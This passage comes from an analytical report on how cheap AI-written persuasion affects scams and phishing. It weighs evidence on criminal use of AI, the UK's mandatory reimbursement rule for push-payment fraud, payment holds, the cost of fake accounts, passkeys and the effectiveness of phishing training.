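Harassment is a useful comparison because harassers don't need to collect money from their victims, so difficulty cashing out can't limit them. Complaints to the FBI about harassment and stalking rose by 22 percent in 2024 and then by 85 percent in 2025, to 21,557. That is a much bigger increase than for romance scams, as one would expect if labor had been the limit. But the increase is weak evidence by itself. Only 763 of the complaints mentioned AI, and in 2025 the FBI also stopped listing crimes against children separately, which may have moved some complaints into the harassment and stalking category.

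### How much criminals use AI

Researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collect posts from underground forums, where criminals trade tools and advice. In earlier work, researchers at the center found that much of the labor in cybercrime is dull work, such as maintaining servers and answering customers. AI could plausibly take over much of it.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which draws on the center's archive, concludes that reports of AI turning novices into capable cybercriminals have so far been overstated. One reason is that newcomers to the forums value the company and teaching of other members, which a chatbot doesn't replace. The forums are better evidence about hacking than about romance scams, because they attract hackers and people who sell to them. A scam compound in Myanmar trains its own workers and has little reason to discuss its methods on a forum.

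Anthropic's 2026 analysis of 832 accounts it had banned has a different bias. The sample includes only people who used the company's AI and were caught, so it can help show which tasks criminals give to a model, but not what share of criminals use AI.

Blockchain analysis firms report much larger effects. In early 2026 Chainalysis estimated that scam operations with payments to AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for other operations. Interpol has also described fraud that uses AI as 4.5 times as profitable. The matching numbers suggest that Interpol was repeating Chainalysis's estimate rather than providing independent evidence.

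The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the difference. Large operations buy more of everything, so they would be more likely to pay an AI vendor even if the software did nothing for them. Chainalysis also sells tracing software to banks and police forces, so it has a commercial interest in a growing threat. Its payment records could support a better test that compares how each operation's income changed after its first payment to an AI vendor with how income changed at similar operations that never paid one.

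### Evidence that could separate the two limits

The most direct evidence would be the number of people who agree to pay and the number whose money the scammers receive. If labor was the limit, both numbers should rise together after a gang adopts AI. If cash-out was the limit, agreements should rise much faster than completed payments, and chat logs should show scammers delaying or dropping people who were ready to pay. Police who raid compounds seize phones and computers that may hold these records, but researchers seldom see them.

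Prices would also help identify the limit. If cashing out is the tighter limit, automating conversation should drive up what gangs pay for bank accounts and laundering. If labor is the limit, gangs that adopt AI should hire fewer people to chat, or get more paying victims per worker, without a sharp rise in the price of accounts. Forum archives already contain advertisements for accounts, though an asking price doesn't prove a sale.

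Sudden disruptions could also help show whether labor or cash-out limits a syndicate. If a raid frees several thousand workers but leaves the syndicate's launderers alone, a lasting fall in payments would suggest that labor was the limit. Cash-out would be the more likely limit if payments fell lastingly after the authorities closed a laundering service but left the workforce intact. Annual totals are too coarse for this test, so researchers would need weekly payments to each syndicate and would have to track any money that moved to another compound or launderer.

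## Stopping the money: payment delays and liability for losses

However little effort it takes to persuade a victim, the money still has to leave their account and reach the scammer. Delaying a payment or closing a mule's account works the same way whether a trafficked worker or an LLM wrote the messages. Payment controls could therefore replace attacker effort as a safeguard against fraud, but not against harassment or extremist recruitment, which need no payment.

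Let b be the chance that a bank stops the payment after a victim has agreed to make it. The attack rule then becomes

p × (1 − b) × G > C

Suppose a scammer expects to take $20 on average from each person they target. If each attempt costs $15 in human work, banks can make the scam unprofitable by stopping just over a quarter of the payments. If an LLM does the work for $1, banks have to stop more than 95 percent. Stopping half the payments would still halve the losses, but the scammer would keep trying.

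In June 2026, the UK was still the only country that required banks to reimburse people tricked into sending money, according to the Reuters reporter Phoebe Seers.

### Who pays for a scam in Britain

British banks call this crime authorized push payment (APP) fraud, because the customer authorizes the payment. Until 2024, refunds depended on a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed it refunded 68 percent of what their customers lost. Other firms refunded 17 percent, a figure that excludes one bank with its own refund guarantee.

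The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required refunds for scam victims since October 7, 2024. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), carried out for the PSR, the victim's bank must normally refund the loss within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100. The firm that received the money then covers half of the refund. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities that pay through Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant transfer system. The Bank of England has a similar rule for CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments.

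A bank can refuse a refund if the customer took too little care, for instance by ignoring a relevant warning or reporting the scam late. It can't use this exception when a vulnerability, such as an illness, materially affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. Victims have 13 months from the payment to claim. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or, in most cases, transfers between a person's own accounts.

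The biggest change was making the receiving firm liable for part of the loss. If a mule's account takes in £9,000, the firm that holds the account now owes £4,500. Before the rule, it generally owed nothing, so it had little financial reason to look closely at its customers.

Reimbursing victims does not by itself take money from the scammer. Sending firms recovered only 16 percent of the value of reimbursable claims, so the industry paid for most of the refunds. The rule makes fraud less profitable only if having to pay refunds leads firms to stop more payments.

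Some firms did respond that way. One that hadn't signed the old code told Frontier Economics that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" it made in fraud controls. It added machine-learning models, a way to hold risky payments, and closer monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were about 50 percent lower than it had forecast. Signatories more often said that the rule had sped up work they had already planned, especially on mule accounts.

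Controls on mule accounts matter most if cashing out is the step that limits fraud. Firms reported profiling new accounts, using outside companies to identify mule networks, and freezing money they suspected had already passed through another mule. They took fewer steps to stop money from leaving mule accounts than to stop it from arriving. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) reports that its members disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025. Customers made 519,433 scam payments that year, so most mules probably escaped unless a typical mule received about 40 of them.

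### Checking the name and holding the payment

Two other controls act before the money leaves. Confirmation of Payee compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. The largest banking groups introduced it from 2020, and more than 320 organizations now offer it, according to PSR's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*.

The check can help someone who means to pay a solicitor and has received a criminal's account number, but not someone who wants to pay the person deceiving them. According to UK Finance, losses to scams that redirect a payment away from a legitimate recipient, such as fake invoices and calls from a supposed bank, fell from £220 million in 2020 to £139 million in 2025. Over the same period, losses to scams in which the victim pays the intended recipient, such as fake investments and romances, rose from £201 million to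 £437 million.

Cases in which someone posed as the police or a bank fell by 80 percent between 2021 and 2025. UK Finance credits advertising campaigns and warnings during payment. But name checks spread over the same years, and scammers may also have moved to stories that worked better, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. The figures also show that losses grew in the scams that rely most on a false relationship or a false opportunity, where an LLM can do much of the persuading.

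The other control is delaying payments. Since October 30, 2024, a bank has been able to hold a payment beyond the usual limit if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains that the bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. The bank must also need the time to make inquiries with the customer or someone else, and the delay can be no longer than necessary. Guidance from the FCA (2024), Britain's financial conduct regulator, also covers holding suspicious incoming payments.

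Delaying a payment helps against a scammer who relies on panic, but less against one who has spent months winning the victim's trust, because the scammer can keep talking to the victim while the bank waits. Keeping a nervous victim committed takes a human scammer time, but an LLM can do it for almost nothing. Against scams built on trust, the delay therefore helps mainly if someone else reaches the victim in the meantime.

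### Did losses fall?

UK Finance's totals rose after the reimbursement rule began. The figures for 2026 come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APP fraud cases | 195,996 | 232,427 | 231,474 | 248,070 | 138,345 |
| Losses | £583m | £460m | £484m | £576m | £316m |
| Share returned to victims | 44% | 62% | 56% | 61% | 65% |
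| Losses not returned | £326m | £172m | £212m | £222m | £110m |

UK Finance has revised its total for 2024 upward from £451 million. Losses in 2025 were almost back to their 2021 level, and in the first half of 2026 they were 22 percent higher than a year earlier.

Frontier Economics nevertheless found that fraud had fallen. It collected data from 23 payment firms and dated each scam by when the victim paid, whereas UK Finance dates it by when the firm closed the claim. By Frontier's measure, the monthly value of scams over Faster Payments was 21 percent lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, though it rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in lower-value scams.

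Both results can be right. Victims take a long time to discover investment scams, so many of the claims that firms closed in 2025 concerned payments made before October 2024. To make its comparison fair, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months of paying. This leaves out many of the longest scams, so the evaluation can't show whether the rule has reduced investment fraud.

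Delayed reporting doesn't explain the whole gap, however. Excluding investment scams, the losses UK Finance reported were £352 million in 2023, £326 million in 2024 and £355 million in 2025, so they stayed roughly flat rather than falling by a fifth. Some of the remaining gap comes from payments abroad and payments by companies, which the evaluation excluded. Cases of advance-fee fraud more than doubled in the first half of 2026. Someone who pays a deposit on a holiday rental that doesn't exist will usually find out within months, so late reports of old scams are unlikely to explain that increase.

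Better evidence on investment scams should arrive soon. One claims company estimates that its clients took an average of 18 months to report them. If that is typical, most of the investment claims that firms close from mid-2026 onward will concern payments made under the rule. It would then be hard to attribute continued growth to payments made before the rule.

### How much of the fall came from the rule?

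In its response to the evaluation, the PSR stated that losses fell by £73 million "due to the policy". Frontier Economics' evaluation concludes only that the rule was a key driver of the fall, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group.

Its best evidence is a comparison between firms. The five that had received the most fraud, relative to the value of their payments, cut their rates by 52 to 94 percent. The five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23 percent, and some not at all. This fits the incentives, since the firms facing the largest bills improved most. But firms with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway, and some with an unusually good 2023 would have got worse. On the sending side, the rate rose by 64 percent at one of the firms where it had been lowest. The interviews make it more likely that the rule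 had a real effect, but they can't show how large it was.

Losses had also been falling before refunds became mandatory. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports that they were 18 percent lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier. Frontier Economics treats most of 2024 as a transition period because firms had known the final policy since the PSR published it in December 2023. Some of the early decline could equally have come from other causes. Smaller firms were adopting name checks in October 2023 and October 2024, and the power to delay payments came only three weeks after mandatory refunds.

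However, the comparison with 2023 assumes that fraud would have stayed level without the rule. If fraud was rising because persuading victims took less effort, the rule may have prevented more than £73 million of fraud a year.

The reimbursement rate also depends on which losses one counts. Frontier Economics found that firms refunded 54 percent of all domestic consumer losses before the rule and 65 percent after it. The PSR (2026) reports a rate of 88 percent, but only for losses in claims that qualify. Consumers made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, of which 301,500 qualified. UK Finance's figures for personal accounts show a slight fall, from 68 percent in 2023 to 64 percent in 2025. These figures include payments abroad, and they come only from UK Finance members, so they may not reflect improvements at other firms.

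Customers' refunds still depend heavily on which firm they use. Individual firms refunded between 21 and 94 percent of confirmed losses, although differences in record-keeping explain some of that spread.

### Scams outside the rule

If banks make one payment route harder to use, scammers can ask for the money another way. Losses have grown through most of the routes the rule does not cover.

| Route | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 |
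|---|---|---|
| APP payments abroad | £25.9m | £69.6m |
| APP transfers within one bank | £2.6m | £9.2m |
| APP payments to cryptocurrency exchanges (estimate) | £59m | £153m |
| Remote purchases with stolen card details | £360.5m | £423.5m |
| Criminals breaking into online, phone or mobile banking | £151.7m | £104.4m |

Frontier Economics estimates that individuals accounted for £39 million of the rise in payments abroad. If the rule caused all of that rise, the extra payments would offset more than half of the £73 million fall. But payments abroad had already reached £49.9 million in 2024, when the rule was in force for less than three months. More than half of the increase therefore came too early for the rule to have caused it, unless scammers were reacting to controls that banks introduced before the rule took effect.

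The estimate for cryptocurrency losses comes from 13 firms with just over half the market. These losses had been growing since the second quarter of 2023, so some of the growth probably reflects wider use of cryptocurrency. Most firms also include cryptocurrency payments in the data behind the £73 million figure, so subtracting them again would count them twice.

There is little sign that fraud has shifted to cards. Criminals commit card fraud differently, by using stolen details or tricking people into revealing one-time passcodes. Total losses from payments that customers didn't authorize were £709 million in 2023 and £703 million in 2025.

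The gaps matter most for romance-baiting. Suppose a victim sends £60,000 to a cryptocurrency exchange, buys coins and transfers them to a fake trading platform. The name check finds nothing wrong, because the exchange is who the victim means to pay. The refund rule doesn't cover the payment to the exchange, and the second transfer doesn't go through a bank. The bank can intervene only if it becomes suspicious at the first step. Banks appear to question payments to exchanges more closely than ordinary ones, but the refund rule gives them no direct financial reason to.

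Even a victim who pays an ordinary British account may not be reimbursed. Someone who takes 18 months to realize an investment was fake has missed the 13-month deadline for claims. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) lists the deadline and the treatment of some investment scams among the matters for discussion before a decision in May 2027.

### Do refunds make people careless?

Banks have long worried that people who expect a refund will take less care. The PSR sees no sign that people have become significantly less careful, and firms have rejected only 3 percent of claims for lack of caution. The rejection rate is limited evidence of how careful customers are, because it partly depends on what banks can prove. Several firms told Frontier Economics that the exception allowing them to reject claims on this ground is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless.

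A survey in January 2025 found that only 24 percent of consumers knew about the rule. People who don't know about refunds can't rely on them, so the effect could still appear as awareness grows. PSR's *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that reimbursed victims feel more vigilant. But they have been through a scam, and may not behave like people who only know that banks give refunds.

A related fear is that customers will invent scams to collect refunds. Firms rejected 0.5 percent of claims by value on these grounds, though a few suspect there are more invented claims than they can prove.

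### Holding up honest payments

Any system that stops scams will also stop some legitimate payments, because scams are such a small share of the total. According to Frontier Economics, about £116 of every £1 million sent over Faster Payments was lost to scams in the rule's first year. If a bank's software caught half of that money and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of legitimate money, it would hold about £1,000 in legitimate payments and £58 in scam payments for every £1 million sent, a ratio of about 17 to 1.

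Most of those customers would lose only time, but a delay can matter a lot to someone buying a house. Frontier Economics found more friction, mainly for payments that banks consider risky, and no clear evidence that people were using Faster Payments less. It doesn't report how many legitimate payments banks held or refused, so a small number of people could have had serious trouble even as use of the system kept growing.

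The industry also spends an estimated £44 million to £56 million more each year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which is less than the £73 million fall in scams. If one includes scams that victims hadn't yet reported and attributes the whole rise in payments abroad to the rule, the result is between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million a year. These figures leave out the distress that victims avoided and the inconvenience to everyone else.

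### Warnings to people who believe the scammer

A warning on a banking app may not stop a customer who has come to trust the scammer. UK Finance acknowledges that people who believe in an investment are likely to pay regardless of warnings. The payments may also look ordinary. Romance-scam cases in 2025 involved an average of 9.7 payments of about £640 each, and scammers usually begin with smaller amounts.

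IMLPO's *Why behavioural science may be the missing piece*, which discusses research the PSR commissioned from the economist John Gathergood, also says that the customer may already be committed to the scammer's story by the time a generic message such as "be aware of scams" appears. More warnings could make matters worse. Grant Thornton's *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics* describes "alert fatigue", in which people see so many warnings that they stop noticing the one that matters, and calls for randomized trials to find out which interventions work.

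A large bank could run such trials fairly easily. It could randomly assign customers making risky payments to a standard warning, a warning about one specific kind of scam, or a delay followed by a phone call. It would then need to follow them for a year or more, since a victim who cancels a payment today may pay by another route next week. Frontier Economics' evaluation can't isolate the effect of each measure, because firms introduced warnings, holds and monitoring together.

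Many banks rely on people for the hardest cases. Their specialist teams call customers and try to get them to reconsider, which some in the industry call "breaking the spell". Under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect a scam can call the police. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came into a branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. A staff member raised the alarm, and the police arrested two men waiting outside in a van.

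The scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and, by UK Finance's count, kept £58.8 million from criminals. That total assumes that the customers would otherwise have paid. The scheme also depends largely on customers speaking to someone in person, but branch payments accounted for only 6 percent of APP losses in 2025, compared with 52 percent for mobile banking.

These conversations take the bank's time, just as scams used to take the scammer's. If AI lets scammers bring ten times as many people to the point of paying, banks will have to talk ten times as many customers out of it. Automated holds and controls on mule accounts are easier to scale up as attempts increase, but they are weakest when a customer insists that the payment is genuine.

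### Should platforms pay too?

Banks argue that they are paying for crimes that start elsewhere. UK Finance reports that 66 percent of APP cases in 2025 began online and 17 percent through phone networks. Online cases tend to be small, so they made up only 32 percent of losses. UK Finance wants technology and telecom companies to contribute money to fraud prevention, which would also reduce the burden on its members.

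There is a practical case for sharing the cost, as well as one based on fairness. A social network can remove a fraudulent advertisement before anyone sees it, while a bank must deal separately with each customer who believed it. In one trial, a major platform detected 30 percent more fraudulent advertisements when it used intelligence from the banks. Making platforms liable could give them a stronger reason to use such information, as the 50 percent charge appears to have done for firms that received stolen money. The PSR's plans are more modest. Its December 2026 consultation covers annual data collection on the platforms that scammers use most, which could embarrass those companies but wouldn't make them pay towards the losses.

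## Making contact and stolen passwords costly again

A bank can stop a payment only after a scammer has persuaded someone to make it. Other safeguards act earlier, either by requiring money or effort for each attempt at contact or by making a stolen password useless.

### Charging for each email

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message. The recipient's computer can check the answer almost instantly. Someone who writes a few emails a day would hardly notice the delay, but someone who sends millions would need many computers.

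Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. Running a computer cost about $1 a day, including its purchase price, electricity and internet connection. A spammer who wanted to earn $100 a day from 100 machines therefore needed each machine to bring in $2 a day. Spammers had once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents per email, so 2,000 emails would bring in $2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle that takes 43 seconds would limit each machine to about 2,000 emails a day.

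Spammers would buy fast machines, and even the best puzzles took four times as long on a slow computer as on a fast one. The owner of a slow computer could therefore send only about 500 emails a day, about eight times the 60 legitimate emails that the average computer sent.

Spammers could also infect other people's computers and use them to solve the puzzles. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million such machines. People sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, so keeping spam to 1 percent of that meant limiting each infected machine to 250 emails a day. Each puzzle would then have to take 346 seconds, which would limit a computer to only about four times as many emails as the average one sent.

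Many people send far more email than average. In one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, these limits would have blocked legitimate email from 0.6 to 1.6 percent of them. Measured by the hour, the limits would have affected 5 to 13 percent, because people often switch on a computer and send several messages at once. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email wasn't workable. CircleID reports that Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers had made the idea unusable.

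Tailored attacks make the problem much worse because each email is worth far more to the attacker. The table uses the same cost of $1 per computer per day and the profits from the phishing experiments. The two larger profits already account for the attacker's wages.

| Attack | Profit the puzzle must cancel | Time per puzzle | Computing time for 60 legitimate emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam (Laurie and Clayton) | up to 0.1 cents | 43 seconds | 43 minutes |
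| AI-tailored, 10% click, 1 click in 167 pays | 5 cents | 1.2 hours | 3 days |
| AI-tailored, 54% click, 1 click in 167 pays | 35 cents | 8.4 hours | 21 days |
| AI-tailored, 54% click, 1 click in 13 pays | $5.70 | 5.7 days | 11 months |

The 43-second puzzle would add about half a percent to the 9 cents that a tailored email costs. An attacker could avoid even that expense by using stolen computers. At one email a minute, the rate in the phishing model, six infected machines would be enough to solve the 346-second puzzles. A price per message hurts people who send a lot of messages, but a tailored attack can be profitable at a volume not much higher than a busy office's.

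One objection at the time was that email systems could require a puzzle only for a first message to a stranger. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might change the calculation but would add a lot of complications. The change isn't enough here, because at 8.4 hours per puzzle, someone who writes to two strangers a day would need about 17 hours of computing each day.

### What a fake account costs

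Most platforms add a small cost to opening an account by requiring a phone number. The platform texts a code to the number and the user types it in. Vendors sell these verifications in bulk, often using racks of SIM cards known as SIM farms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index of the vendors' daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

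According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, an account verification in the year to July 2025 cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The worldwide average was 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The index's averages give more weight to vendors with more verifications in stock, according to COTSI's *Methodology*. These are asking prices, so they don't show how many accounts people bought.

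The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so someone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can comment on American politics without most readers noticing. Consistent with this explanation, prices rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram.

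A working fake account can cost more than the list price of a verification, because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's worked more than 90 percent of the time. Much of the difference came from whether the vendor used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which many platforms now block. If a buyer has to pay for failures, a 21 percent success rate makes each working account cost almost five times the list price.

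The list price can also overstate an attacker's cost per account, because one phone number can verify several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues modeled this in *Identity Amortization* (2026) with prices from 2013 and 2014, when a code cost 14 cents and a SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents. If each card verified five accounts, assuming one number per account overstated the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Some numbers are free. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that public disposable numbers were receiving millions of messages a year for creating fake accounts, up from thousands in a 2018 measurement.

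Platforms can respond by limiting how many accounts can share a phone number. In Maleki and colleagues' model, with SIM cards at 42 cents, a limit of three accounts per number would raise the cost of 60 fake accounts from $5.38 to $8.74, while someone who needs one account would pay nothing extra. Raising the price of single verification codes would cost honest users more without affecting an attacker who uses SIM cards. Some of the burden of a limit would fall on families who share a phone, whom the model leaves out.

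### How much an account adds per target

As in the harassment calculation, a fake account adds a/m to the cost of each target, where a is its price and m is the number of people it reaches. An attack stops being profitable when

a > m × (p × G − c)

where p × G is the expected take and c is all the other costs per target. The last row of the table uses the lower price that scam compounds pay for a bought identity.

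| Price of the account | Reaches 1 person | Reaches 10 | Reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents (X or Instagram, average) | 10 cents | 1 cent | 0.1 cents |
| $1.02 (WhatsApp, average) | $1.02 | 10 cents | 1 cent |
| $4.93 (Japan, average) | $4.93 | 49 cents | 5 cents |
| $70 (bought identity) | $70 | $7 | 70 cents |

Suppose an attacker sends tailored messages through a social network and earns 35 cents per target before paying for accounts. Removing each account after ten messages would make the attack unprofitable if accounts sold at the Japanese price. If they cost 10 cents each, no removal policy would work, because an account that reached only one person would still earn more than it cost.

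A scam that makes $19 per target is much harder to deter by raising the price of an account. Even a $70 account would deter that scammer only if the platform removed it before it reached a fourth person. Only the account's price divided by the number of people it reaches before removal matters, so finding a fake account twice as fast deters the scammer as much as doubling its price. Faster detection doesn't raise the price for honest users, though it can lock some of them out by mistake.

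### Banning SIM farms

In April 2025, Britain became the first country in Europe to move to ban SIM farms. The Cambridge researchers suggest tracking the effect with their index, which is a good test because a successful ban should raise the price of British numbers while leaving other prices about the same. Russia's ban on registering accounts for other people gives an early indication of what to expect. By September 2025, vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but those operating from Russia still sold numbers from other countries. A national ban can therefore reduce the supply of local numbers, which matters for WhatsApp, but it does little for platforms where a foreign number works just as well.

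Police can also close the farms. In October 2025, police in Latvia and several other countries shut down a service with 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 active cards. According to Europol, its customers had created more than 49 million accounts. A single supplier can matter a lot, but the raid would raise the cost of an attack only for as long as other vendors couldn't fill the gap.

Phone farms, which are racks of real handsets, get around checks that look for a physical device. They cost more to set up, but that cost is spread over many accounts. If a $60 secondhand phone supports 20 accounts over its life, it adds $3 to the cost of each. Based on the table above, that $3 could matter for a scam that earns cents per target, but would hardly matter for romance-baiting.

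### Identity checks and anonymity

Identity checks can raise an attacker's costs much further. *SoK* (2023) estimates that an attacker abroad would spend about $17 million a month, or about $2,800 per user, to run 6,200 fake users if each had to prove they were a real, distinct person in the right country. This assumes the attacker hires local staff at $4,000 a month each. Paying people a few dollars to verify an account and hand it over would be far cheaper, and scam compounds use bought identities, which suggests that such shortcuts exist.

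These checks are hardest on people who have good reasons to hide their names or have no identity papers. A dissident facing the harassment campaigns described earlier would have to trust a platform with their passport. Discord disclosed in October 2025 that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos, many of them submitted to prove age. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official ID. South Korea required real names on large websites from 2007, but its Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012. The court found that illegal posts had not fallen significantly and noted that users had moved to foreign sites.

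In 2024, researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities proposed a compromise called a personhood credential. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The holder can then use cryptography to prove this to a website without giving a name, and each website gets a different pseudonym. A platform could limit each person to one account without learning who they are. The dating studio that ran more than 4,700 AI personas would then have needed a different person's credential for each one.

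It could still have rented them. Someone who never uses dating apps might place little value on a credential that lets them open a dating profile, and an issuer can't easily tell whether its holder has lent it out. The limit of one account also makes a mistaken ban more serious, because an innocent user can't open another. Personhood credentials have had no large trial against scams, so their effect on the price of a fake account is unknown.

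### Why a passkey doesn't work on a fake site

Stronger logins protect people even if attackers can contact them for free. An attacker can trick someone into typing a password into a fake page. A one-time code sent by text has the same weakness, because the fake page can pass it to the real site within seconds. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key that the user never sees or types.

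1. When someone sets up a passkey, their device creates a pair of matching keys for that website. The website gets the public key. The private key stays on the device or in an encrypted password manager.

2. To log in, the website sends the browser a random number. The browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the web address it is actually connected to.

3. The user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The device uses the private key to sign the random number together with the web address.

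4. The website checks the signature with the public key and logs the user in.

A fake site has a different address, so the browser finds no passkey for it. Passing along the real site's random number doesn't help the attacker, because the browser won't use that site's passkey at the wrong address. The user doesn't have to notice that the site is fake, so a more convincing email doesn't help either. Stealing the website's list of public keys is also useless, because those keys can only check signatures.

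A phishing campaign in 2022 provided something close to a natural experiment. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) cites a count of 9,931 accounts compromised at more than 130 organizations. The communications company Twilio reported that attackers had used stolen employee passwords to enter its systems. At the internet company Cloudflare, which received a very similar attack, three employees typed their passwords into a fake page. The attackers still couldn't log in because Cloudflare required physical security keys, which work the same way as passkeys.

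Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had reported or confirmed a takeover of a work account since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. Its researchers reported in 2019 that codes sent by text stopped 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks on Google users but only 76 percent of targeted ones. They found no successful targeted phishing of anyone who used only security keys. Those users were probably unusually careful. The employee record is better evidence because everyone at the company had to use a key.

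By the end of 2024, more than 15 billion accounts could use passkeys, according to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard. Far fewer people had set one up. Google reported 800 million accounts with passkeys and 2.5 billion passkey logins over two years, or about three per account. People often stay logged in for months, so the low number doesn't prove that they went back to passwords. Microsoft reported in 2025 that 98 percent of passkey logins succeed, compared with 32 percent of password logins, though some of the failed password logins may have been attackers guessing.

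Passkey adoption would have to be very high before it discouraged attacks on everyone else. In the phishing model's lowest case, an email costs 9 cents and brings in an average of 44 cents. If an attacker can't tell who uses a passkey, about four in five targets would need one before the average email lost money. But anyone who replaces a password with a passkey gets its protection immediately, whatever other people do.

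### Attacks that still get through

Many websites keep the password as a backup. An attacker can then use a fake page to claim that the passkey isn't working and ask for the password. The protection is complete only if the site also removes the weaker ways to access an account.

Device-code phishing works even on a genuine site. Televisions and other devices without a good keyboard let people log in by entering a short code on their phone or laptop. An attacker can start such a login and persuade the target to enter the code. The web address is real, so the passkey works normally, but the target has approved the attacker's device. In February 2025, Microsoft described a group, probably aligned with Russia, that had used this method since August 2024. The group often befriended targets through messaging apps before sending a fake meeting invitation. AI can do much of that work, which makes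 the attack easier, and passkeys don't prevent it. Organizations can block it by turning off device-code logins for staff who don't need them.

Account recovery is harder to secure. People lose their phones and need another way into their accounts, and an attacker can pretend to be one of them. In 2023, criminals reportedly entered the systems of MGM Resorts after calling its help desk and posing as an employee. Rozema and Davis cite a loss of about $100 million. A company can require staff to appear in person or use a spare key, but stricter recovery also locks out more honest people. In one Google experiment, 38 percent of users didn't have access to their phone when Google asked them to use it.

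Malware can also copy the file that keeps someone logged in, so the attacker never has to log in. Passkeys don't prevent romance-baiting either, because the victim logs in to their own bank and sends the money.

### Does training help?

Most organizations still rely heavily on teaching people to recognize phishing. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested such training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight monthly rounds in 2023, the hospital sent everyone simulated phishing emails based on ten stories. It randomly assigned employees to five groups, which determined what they saw when they clicked. Four groups received training, each with a different combination of format (a page to read or an interactive exercise) and content (general advice or advice about the email they had just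 fallen for). The fifth group saw only an error page.

Averaged over the ten emails, the trained groups clicked about 12 percent of the time and the untrained group 13.8 percent, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The difference was too consistent to be chance, but an attacker could cancel it out by sending 14 percent more emails, which costs almost nothing with AI.

The choice of story mattered far more. A fake request to reset an Outlook password fooled 1.8 percent of recipients, while a supposed change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8 percent. If AI helps attackers find stories like the second, the added clicks will far outnumber those that training prevents. By the end of the eight months, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once. The hospital also required separate annual security training, but employees who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had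 completed it many months earlier.

The effect was small partly because people ignored the lessons. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Among employees in the interactive groups, those who had finished an exercise had 19 percent lower odds of clicking afterward than those who had not. They may simply have been more conscientious, though people who finished the reading pages showed no such improvement.

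The study covers one organization and counts clicks rather than stolen passwords. Some of the untrained group may also have learned to be careful from the error page. Even so, Ho and colleagues suggest that an organization with limited money would probably do better with technical protections, such as hardware security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the right site.

Other researchers have found larger effects when training is mandatory. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies owned by one European group. Anyone who fell for a test had to complete a short course before returning to work. The share of successful attacks fell from 8.5 percent to about 4.2 percent within six months. But the whole workforce was in the program, and the test emails ranged from fooling nobody to fooling 36 percent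 of recipients, so a change in the mix of emails could have caused some or all of the fall.

*Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?* is a reply to the hospital study by Grimes, writing for the training company KnowBe4. He says that customers' click rates fall from over 30 percent to under 5 percent with training and at least one test a month, and he acknowledges his bias. The hospital also tested roughly monthly, so frequency doesn't explain the disagreement. His figures cover a huge number of customers but include no untrained comparison group, and companies that keep up a monthly program may differ from those that don't.

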